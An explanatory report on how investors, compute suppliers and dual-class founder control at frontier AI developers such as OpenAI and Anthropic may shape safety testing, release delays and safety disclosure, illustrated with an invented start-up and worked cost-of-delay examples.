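# Investor pressure, founder control and safety disclosure at frontier AI developers

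## Who funds, owns and controls a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies need a great deal of outside capital, their founders often have more power than their ownership share would give them, and they release new models within months of each other. People who study the industry disagree about how these conditions affect safety. Some think investors and founders rush the work, while others think they protect safety, and outsiders often can't tell who is right from what the companies publish.

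Frontier AI developers need unusually large amounts of capital, even for technology companies. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the money it had raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If revenue keeps growing fast, it can cover part of that gap, but investors and lenders would have to cover the rest. OpenAI, which has also filed for an IPO, is in a similar position. In Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), the market analyst Nate Elliott said the company has few other ways to raise the capital it needs.

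### From founding to a public listing

An invented start-up, Larkfield, shows how control changes hands as a company raises money. Its two founders start with all 10 million common shares, each carrying one vote, and elect themselves as directors.

Larkfield soon needs computers, and a venture capital fund (a fund that buys stakes in young companies) pays $20 million for 2.5 million new shares. The founders still have their 10 million shares, but these are now 80% of the total. This reduction is called dilution, and it happens again in every later round. A second round brings in $300 million for 20% of the company and leaves the founders with 64%. In a third, a cloud computing company pays $2 billion for 25%, and the founders lose their majority, dropping to 48% without having sold any shares.

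Unlike the founders, the investors hold preferred shares. When someone buys the company, these shares usually let the holder either take back the original investment before common shareholders receive anything, or convert to common shares and take a percentage of the price. Larkfield's investors have put in $2.32 billion. If the company does badly and sells for $1.5 billion, the investors take all of it and the founders' 48% is worth nothing. If it sells for $20 billion, all the investors convert and the founders receive $9.6 billion. Founders and investors can therefore want different things from the same gamble.

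Preferred shares also give investors powers over the company. The first fund to invest in Larkfield asked for a seat on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. After the third round, the board has two founders, two investors and one independent director whom both sides accept. Larkfield also needs the investors' consent to sell itself, rewrite its charter or issue shares that rank above theirs. These vetoes protect the investment and seldom cover product releases, so an investor who wants to speed up or delay a model's release has to work through the directors or use the prospect of further funding.

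Control over resources that a developer depends on may matter more than formal rights. The legal scholar Weiss observes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that entrepreneurs, investors or both typically control a start-up, and that board seats and vetoes are only one part of that control. Whoever supplies the money, computing power or expertise that a start-up cannot do without also has influence over its decisions. Larkfield's cloud investor, for example, owns a quarter of the shares and runs the machines on which Larkfield trains its models.

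Most American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where directors have a duty of care (to inform themselves before they decide) and a duty of loyalty (to act for the company and its shareholders, not for their own gain). Weiss thinks the fear that the law forces directors to release a profitable model at once is largely overstated. Directors can put safety first if they can plausibly argue that doing so raises the company's value in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Lawsuits are also rare among venture-backed companies, because investors who sue founders damage their own reputations. A public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted, requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Larkfield has an ordinary board, so shareholder law gives its directors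 wide discretion to delay a dangerous model but very little reason to do so.

Finally, Larkfield goes public. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It may first submit a confidential draft, so that the SEC can comment before competitors and journalists read it. It must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June; the public version followed on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November.

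When Larkfield lists, its preferred shares convert to common shares, and the investors lose most of their vetoes and reserved board seats. The company issues new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged total, which reduces the founders' stake to 43%. With one vote per share, other shareholders could now outvote them on who sits on the board, so the founders have arranged for dual-class shares. Theirs carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, which gives the founders 88% of the votes.

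If *f* is the fraction of all shares that carry ten votes, the founders have a majority of votes whenever 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, or *f* is above one eleventh (about 9.1%). They could therefore sell almost four-fifths of their stock and still choose every director. Founder control, in the sense that matters for safety, is this difference between what founders own and what they can decide.

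### Safety practice and safety disclosure

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce harm from its models. Before a release, staff test whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives users or resists correction. They add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and running filters to catch what the training missed. They also protect the model from theft and, after release, watch for misuse. Safety practice also includes decisions that outsiders can't see, especially a decision to delay a release.

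Safety disclosure is what a developer tells outsiders about the risks of its models and how it manages them. The two main documents are the system card (or model card) and the safety framework. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its abilities, tests and safeguards. The safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Safety disclosure also includes incident reports and the risk factors in an S-1, although the latter are written for investors.

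A company can have good safety practices and poor disclosure, or the reverse. Suppose Larkfield spends ten weeks testing a model, finds a way to remove its safeguards, fixes the flaw, and publishes two paragraphs. It may have good reasons for publishing so little, since the details would help attackers, competitors would copy the methods, and lawyers dislike written admissions. Suppose instead that it tests for only four days, on an earlier version of the model than the one it releases, and describes this testing candidly over 150 pages. Its disclosure is then excellent even though its safety practice is poor. Judging by page count would rank the second case above the first, despite the weaker testing.

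Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 as an attempt to sound like a normal business to investors, in which the company played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one critic's interpretation, but the incentive is plausible because a developer's customers, regulators and shareholders do not all want to hear the same thing.

A company's safety practice is harder to study than its disclosure. Outsiders can read system cards and count their omissions, but they learn about practice mostly from the company itself, from people who leave it and from occasional outside tests. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, says it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. Because there is much more evidence on disclosure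 than on practice, it is tempting to judge a company's practice by what it discloses.

### Who controls which developer

The large developers are only partly like Larkfield. Two of them belong to companies that already earn large profits from advertising, though even Google has planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

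OpenAI is still private. The Decoder reported that Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and held about 27% of the company after a restructuring in 2025. OpenAI confidentially filed an S-1 in June 2026, but the filing was still not public at the start of December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the expected listing in the first half of 2027 but cites no source for that date.

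The table also includes Zhipu, a Chinese developer that makes the GLM models, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The funding figure for Safe Superintelligence is from 2025.

| Developer | Main source of money | Who elects the board | Listed in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft and other private investors; customers | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | No; its draft S-1 is still confidential |
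| Anthropic | Private investors, business partners and customers; a share sale in November 2026 | A trust with no financial stake elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands | Yes, on Nasdaq |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet, which lives mainly on advertising | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Through Alphabet, on Nasdaq |
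| Meta | Advertising; borrowing | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Yes, on Nasdaq |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Rockets and satellite internet; a share sale in June 2026 | Shareholders; Elon Musk's shares carry extra votes | Yes |
| Zhipu | Private and state-backed Chinese funds; a share sale in January 2026 | Shareholders | Yes, in Hong Kong |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture capital, about $3 billion by spring 2025 | Founders and investors, on terms they have not published | No |

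The people who elect a board do not directly decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Stokel-Walker reports, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. A committee of the Foundation has the formal power to halt a release. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who decides. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. Executives therefore normally decide, and the people named in the table's third column have influence when they are willing to overrule or replace those executives.

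### Three claims and their rivals

Critics of the industry often argue that investors push developers to move faster. The price of Larkfield's next round depends on its growth, a competitor's new model can take its customers within weeks, and a director who represents a fund will ask what another month of testing is worth. Skipping that month may harm people other than the company and its owners. Economists call this external harm, and the owners have less reason to prevent it because it falls on others.

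Others argue that investors encourage caution, because they have the most money to lose if a disaster leads to lawsuits, bans or lost customers, and because their capital pays for testing. Weiss adds that OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns, which the company meant to protect the public, gave investors less reason to support stricter safety standards. Such standards can mean giving up value today for the sake of future gains, and capped investors could not share in large future gains. Whether investors encourage caution depends largely on how much of the possible harm would become a financial loss for the company.

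OpenAI's delayed listing shows how hard it can be to tell the two accounts apart, because safety concerns, a wish for a higher valuation and weak investor demand would each have led to a delay. Altman told Fortune in September that, with everything happening in safety, this would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and that the company felt no pressure to do so (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In June, though, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had described him as holding out for a higher valuation. By December, according to EconoTimes, weak investor demand had led the company to cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

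A second claim is that founder control removes the checks that would otherwise catch a bad decision. Nobody can outvote Larkfield's founders, and a director who objects too often can lose their seat. The opposing view is that founders who cannot be outvoted can risk disappointing the stock market, and so can hold a model back when a hired chief executive would not dare. Founders may also understand the danger better. Weiss notes that outside directors committed to the public interest tend to know less about the product than the entrepreneurs on the same board.

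Some recent evidence supports the kinder view of founders. Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and Altman and Musk later backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). But a chief executive gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz inferred from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to move together. That may be sensible, since a developer that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one, but it means founder control has not yet produced the unilateral restraint that its defenders say it makes possible.

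The last claim is that short timelines produce less thorough tests and vaguer reports, even where everyone involved means well. Final testing comes late in a model's development and the system card comes later still, so if training overruns and the release date doesn't move, there is less time for both. The contrary argument is that models released frequently differ only a little from predecessors the developer has already tested, that real use exposes faults no laboratory would find, and that automated tests can run overnight. This argument holds only if dangerous abilities emerge gradually from one model to the next and staff repair the faults they find before they have to move on to the next release.

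## How can investors and suppliers of computing power influence safety decisions?

Suppose a developer's safety staff ask for three more months to test a model. Whether investors would support the delay depends on how much it would cost them and which losses it would prevent. An example with invented numbers makes both easy to calculate.

### Who gains from a delay

A hypothetical developer worth $100 billion is deciding whether to wait before releasing a model. Waiting would cost it $2 billion and cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. A disaster would destroy the company and do $1,000 billion of harm to other people. Halving the risk is worth $0.5 billion to the company (0.5% of $100 billion), which is less than the cost of waiting. It is worth $5.5 billion to society, including the company's owners (0.5% of $1,100 billion). Society would therefore gain from waiting, but a company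 that considers only its own value would release the model immediately.

The answer changes for an investor who owns a slice of the whole economy, as an index fund roughly does.

| Who is deciding | Cost of waiting | Expected loss avoided | Net result of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| Society, including the company | $2 billion | $5.5 billion | Gains $3.5 billion |
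| An investor with 1% of the company and nothing else | $20 million | $5 million | Loses $15 million |
| An investor with 1% of the company and 1% of everything the disaster would damage | $20 million | $55 million | Gains $35 million |

The last row overstates the fund's share of the harm, because nobody can hold shares in other people's health or lives. But the fund would still prefer to wait if more than 30% of the external harm ($300 billion) fell on assets that it owned in the same proportion. If the delay sends customers to a rival that the fund also holds shares in, waiting costs the fund less than $20 million. But if the rival's model is equally dangerous, the delay no longer halves the risk.

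Early investors are usually much less diversified. The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic after its first week on the stock market, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). A fund with that much in one company has good reason to care more about that company's share price than about damage elsewhere in the economy.

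There is little evidence that diversified owners act on their broader interest. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* (2024), a research proposal from an AI safety training programme, leaves open whether developers would avoid harming the rest of their investors' portfolios. Such owners would also need a way to influence developers. At Anthropic, the founders can outvote the other shareholders, who cannot elect a single director on their own.

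### Funding in stages and with conditions

Investors seldom provide all their money at once. If a company needs more, investors can look at its recent results before they pay, and its executives know this when they set a release date. In the example, waiting may therefore cost more than $2 billion, because slower growth could lower the company's valuation in the next funding round or make the round fail.

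Some investors write such tests into a contract. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google agreed in March 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion on request, but part of the money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. None of the conditions that Zinner describes concerns safety, though delaying a release for long enough could cause Anthropic to miss a revenue target. Outsiders cannot calculate how long a delay that would take, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic told investors that it had exceeded the targets in the past, so they may never have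 affected a release.

Payment in instalments doesn't always create this pressure. In February 2026 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, subject only to what SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) calls customary closing conditions. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows that the group set dates for its payments of $10 billion each. OpenAI therefore had less reason to fear losing the money if a model was late.

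SoftBank's previous deal was more demanding. On 31 March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that to other investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It paid $7.5 billion in April. Its board later approved the remaining $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete a corporate restructuring, which would open the way to a stock market listing. Muppidi reports this condition in *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*, citing a person with knowledge of the decision. OpenAI restructured, and SoftBank's payment on 26 December brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

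That condition concerned OpenAI's structure, not any particular model. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the directors, so SoftBank did not gain control by investing. But the investment gave OpenAI a very strong reason to change its structure, and a company's structure affects who can stop a release years later. An investor who helped to shape that structure may therefore influence releases without ever objecting to a delay.

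Investors in the largest developers have less influence through board seats and vetoes than the size of their stakes would suggest. After Anthropic's share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor in 2023 but had no seat on its board.

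Venture firms do take board seats at other AI companies. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz has served on the board of the French developer Mistral AI. Adekoya (2025) reviewed four large venture firms and concluded that they tend to put growth ahead of caution. But Adekoya inferred this from public statements and lobbying, and had no internal evidence of what the firms' directors did when a company had to choose between growth and caution.

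### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Developers need computing power as much as they need money, and a few very large companies supply most of it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure by early November 2026. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

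Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments to it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

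Fixed bills make delays more expensive. Anthropic had committed to spend $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $191 million a day, while its third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day. If it had rented its computers by the hour, it could have cut some of this spending during a delay.

Even so, Anthropic did not have to hurry in 2026 to pay its bills. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale, together more than three times the first year's commitments. The danger is greater in later years, if revenue stops growing quickly while the payments continue.

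Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom, which leases it equipment, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo found that these notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, with the interest added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. This kind of credit gives a developer more time at first but raises the amount it must eventually earn.

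It is less clear that the suppliers themselves want faster releases. Google can collect its minimum payments regardless of when Anthropic releases a model. As a shareholder, it benefits when Anthropic grows, but it also sells its own Gemini models and might gain if Anthropic waited. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such suppliers could prioritize their own computing needs and use what they learn about its business to compete with it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

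SpaceX, the owner of xAI, may have the most direct power of this sort. Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from it over terms that run into 2029. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so a direct competitor will be able to withdraw computers that Anthropic relies on. The clause also gives Anthropic some freedom, since it could leave these contracts if a delay reduced its income. It can leave its contracts with Google and Amazon only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

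Anthropic hopes to depend less on its competitors by leasing data centres that other partners will run for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. The leases would reduce suppliers' power over the company but add another large fixed bill.

Zinner cautions that the existence of suppliers' rights does not show that anyone has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. Public filings are a poor guide to whether they have been used. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that both sides named the relationship in only four of 18 cases. OpenAI's spending gives some idea of its dependence on Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to press reports of its accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors.

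### Employees and the removal of Sam Altman

Employees can be investors too, because AI developers pay them partly in shares. An employee with $3 million of stock in the $100 billion developer described earlier would lose about $60,000 if the developer waited, but would avoid an expected loss of only $15,000. Employees may understand the danger better than other shareholders and care more about it. They also have a power that other shareholders lack, because the company can't build anything without them.

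Anthropic has created a class of stock that gives employees votes on a few matters. Employees lose these votes if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board discovered how much influence employees and investors had. The board's position was strong on paper, because it belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. According to TIME, Altman had helped design this structure so that OpenAI could develop AI without the usual market pressures.

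On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. It also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and Brockman then resigned as the company's president.

Microsoft, several venture capitalists and most of OpenAI's staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. The employees owned shares in a company that investors had valued at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Microsoft could offer them jobs and the computing power to continue their work. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again. Two of the directors who had removed him left the board.

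The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and finished in March 2024. According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It did not result from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee the turmoil that followed. WilmerHale concluded that they had broad discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

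OpenAI released only this summary, and Altman returned to the board when the review ended, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported. The summary lists things that did not cause the dismissal, but it omits what Altman told the directors, which was the subject of their original complaint. A board will struggle to oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it, even when no particular model is in dispute.

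The episode is good evidence that investors can be powerful without votes. One reader who replied to *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* pointed out that Microsoft could credibly threaten to hire OpenAI's staff and rebuild its products. OpenAI also had to consider how future investors would judge its treatment of the current ones. But Microsoft's threat worked only because the staff were willing to leave.

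The reversal of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is weak evidence about how investors influence safety decisions. If WilmerHale was right that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal, nobody was asking investors to accept a delay or an extra round of tests. They would probably have resisted a sudden dismissal that threatened an $80 billion company, whatever the reason. The employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry at how little the board explained, as well as worried about their shares. A far better test would be a case in which a board held back a profitable model, explained the danger and then faced demands to release it.

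The events made investors elsewhere pay attention to corporate structure. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that the company's investors and clients had asked him that weekend whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and that he had assured them it could not. Such an assurance can help a company raise money but may also make directors more reluctant to use their powers in an emergency.

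### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics think investors hardly need to apply pressure, because a developer that does not maximise profit will fall behind. To build the most capable models, a developer has to keep buying more computing power, which only big technology companies and very large investors can pay for. These funders have little reason to spend billions on a model that may never go on sale when a less cautious competitor would also take their money. The developer must convince them that it will pursue profit, and over time it can only do that by pursuing it. If the critics are right, the founders' good intentions make little difference.

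Two statements about Anthropic, which its founders set up to put safety first, support the claim that even a cautious developer feels it has to keep pace with its rivals. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that keeping up at the frontier was the company's "overwhelming priority", and wondered what its board would give up when the money ran out. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its AI research.

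*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, adds that Anthropic loosened its safety framework in several steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and the ratings group SaferAI cut the company's risk management score from 2.2 to 1.9. However, the timing is weak evidence of investor pressure, because if Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout these years, any change to the framework, even a stricter one, would have come at a higher valuation than the last.

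The argument is also more convincing over decades than over months. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* accepts that markets favour profit-seeking companies in the long run, but notes that investors often fail to stop a company from making disastrous decisions in the short run, citing the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example. A developer with enough cash for several years could survive delaying a dangerous model by six months, even if it lost some customers.

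Investors have less power when many others want to buy the same shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The offering grew to 980 million shares at $83, and the banks managing it used their option to buy another 147 million. It raised $93.5 billion in total, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies paid a further $26 billion for non-voting shares. With so many willing buyers, Anthropic could easily have replaced an investor who threatened to leave over a delayed model.

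But those buyers expected rapid growth, and Anthropic had told them it would not slow down alone, so their enthusiasm does not show that they would have accepted a costly delay. Demand can also weaken quickly. OpenAI had reportedly cut its private fundraising target by a third by December, which left it less able to ignore its investors.

Some investors back companies that promise caution. Adekoya notes that Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia helped provide $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence, whose declared purpose is to develop superintelligence safely. Such a promise costs investors little money until the company holds back a valuable product.

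Customers may also reward safety. Many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice, so the company could lose sales within weeks of a serious failure. This pressure is strongest for faults that hurt the customers themselves, such as leaked data or broken code. A customer has less reason to leave if the model works well for them but helps someone else carry out a cyberattack.

Insurers would care about harm to outsiders if they had to pay for it. In the delay example, an insurer that covered $10 billion of claims could reduce its premium by about $50 million if the company waited, too little to change the decision. The cover would have to exceed $300 billion for the premium reduction, plus the $0.5 billion the company saves anyway, to outweigh the $2 billion cost of delay. A company worth $100 billion has little reason to buy so much insurance voluntarily, because it would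 go bankrupt long before paying claims of that size.

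## Does founder control protect safety work or remove a check on it?

A founder with most of the votes can overrule people who want a model released sooner or later than the founder does. Legal scholars have developed two opposing theories of what founders do with this freedom. Both theories are about business decisions in general, not safety in particular.

### Vision and private benefit

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani argue that founders want control so they can carry out plans that investors cannot yet judge. A founder may know things outsiders can't check, or may disagree with them about the future. When a plan runs late, investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or right, and they may replace the founder before the plan has had time to work. Goshen and Hamdani call the founder's belief in an above-market return "idiosyncratic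 vision". If the belief is correct, all shareholders gain in proportion to what they own.

The main example is a dispute about delay. The investors who controlled Henry Ford's first car company wanted to sell cars immediately, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At his second company, Ford again resisted going into production, and the investors replaced him. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became very successful. The story doesn't prove that Ford was right to wait, because his replacement at the second company renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had already designed.

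A safety delay can fit this theory well. Suppose a developer's staff find a way to make a model help with cyberattacks. They can't publish the method without helping attackers, so investors have to trust that the danger is real. A founder with control can delay without convincing them. But in Goshen and Hamdani's theory, the founder is trying to make shareholders richer, so the theory fits a delay that prevents a ruinous lawsuit better than one that mainly protects the public.

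Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, warn that the best person to lead a company when it goes public may be the wrong one twenty years later, and nobody can outvote a founder who still holds most of the votes. They give the example of Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom. In 2016, when Redstone was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak or write coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of Viacom but had no influence over the fight for its control.

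The problem grows when a founder sells shares but keeps the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, express this as an inequality. If a founder owns a fraction *a* of the company, a decision that destroys an amount *L* of its value costs the founder *aL*. A founder who gets a private benefit *B* from the decision will prefer it whenever *aL* is less than *B*. For a benefit worth $100 million, a founder with 25% of the company would accept company losses of up to $400 million, and a founder with 5% would accept up to $2 billion. The benefit can also be non-financial, such as a better reputation or the satisfaction of moving the world in a direction the founder favours.

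### Ordering a delay and refusing one

That last kind of benefit can help safety. In the earlier example of a $100 billion developer, waiting cost the company a net $1.5 billion and gained society $3.5 billion. A founder with 5% of the company would bear only $75 million of that loss, and would wait if protecting strangers were worth $100 million to them. Bebchuk and Kastiel could fairly object that the founder is spending other shareholders' money on a personal cause, but society would be better off.

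Now suppose that waiting costs the company only $200 million because its main rival is also late. Waiting still avoids an expected loss of $500 million, so the company would gain a net $300 million. A founder who badly wants to be first may still refuse to wait.

| Founder's stake | Founder's cost of ordering the first delay | Founder's cost of refusing the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $375 million | $75 million |
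| 5% | $75 million | $15 million |

A founder with a small stake loses less money by acting on a personal preference, whether cautious or reckless. Shareholders with enough votes would overrule the founder who refused the second delay. They would also overrule the founder who ordered the first delay, unless they owned much of what a disaster would damage.

Investors might be no more careful than the founder. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may expose a company to excessive risk to pursue a fanciful vision, but adds that hedge funds also have strong incentives to take large risks because their pay depends on their returns.

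A mistaken founder may be easier to replace than Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews economic models in which a more capable bidder wants to take over a company. If the founder holds ordinary shares, the bidder has to buy a large block from someone who knows more about the company's prospects, and the two may fail to agree on a price. If the founder holds high-vote shares, the bidder can buy fewer of them, so the founder's private knowledge matters less and a sale is more likely. This helps safety only if the buyer is more careful than the founder.

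### Research on start-up boards and dual-class shares

Founders of start-ups have gained power over their boards, but investors tend to take control as a company raises more money. Ewens and Malenko (2020), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the directors of 7,780 start-ups between 2002 and 2017. At the first funding round, founders and other executives held a majority of the seats at 47% of the companies. At the second, 36% had shared control, in which an independent director can break a tie between founders and investors. By the fourth, investors held a majority at 62%.

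But this shift towards investors has slowed. After the second funding round, investors controlled the board at 60% of the start-ups that first raised money in 2003, but at only about 25% of those that first did so in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute the change largely to founders' greater bargaining power, as more investors competed to fund start-ups. Investors also lost board control in the industries that benefited most from cloud computing, which made it cheaper to start a company. Starting a frontier AI company is expensive, which should give investors more power, but they also compete fiercely to fund the best-known founders.

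Dual-class shares became more common over the same period. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 companies that listed in the United States from 2000 onwards and found that the proportion with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% to about 35% in 2025. Most of the increase came from venture-backed companies.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compares the valuations of 563 dual-class companies with those of 563 single-class companies matched by industry, size, profitability and listing date. It uses Tobin's Q, roughly the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, dual-class companies averaged 3.20, 14% higher than the 2.81 average for their single-class matches. About seven to nine years after listing, the dual-class companies became less valuable than their matches.

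The early advantage was larger at companies where a founder, especially a relatively young one, still had a senior post. This supports Goshen and Hamdani, while the later decline supports Bebchuk and Kastiel. Cremers and colleagues caution that strong companies may be able to demand dual-class shares, in which case the shares did not cause the high value. The result also depends on the matching, since in a simple comparison of averages across all the companies, the dual-class ones had lower values from the start.

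In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019, revised 2026), Kim, Levit and Michaely followed about 230 companies that adopted dual-class shares after listing and about 350 that gave them up. In the year of adoption, Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept a single class, but the gain had essentially disappeared ten years later. The number of patents also rose, and it stayed higher. Kim and colleagues think founders put more effort into a company when nobody can remove them afterwards. The same protection might encourage safety research, which also takes time to pay off, but patent counts can't show whether it does.

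The evidence on share returns is more favorable to founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. But Adams and Ferreira, who reviewed the wider literature, consider it inconclusive on whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value.

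They also found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer in office, which counts against the idea that the shares mainly keep founders in their jobs. But Cremers and colleagues found that, among founders who were managers when their company listed, 88% of those at dual-class companies still had a leadership role eight years later, compared with 76% at single-class companies. These figures include founders who had become ordinary directors, so both findings can be true.

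Almost all of this research measures the value of companies rather than the safety of their products. By that measure, the rushed release in the delay example was the better decision.

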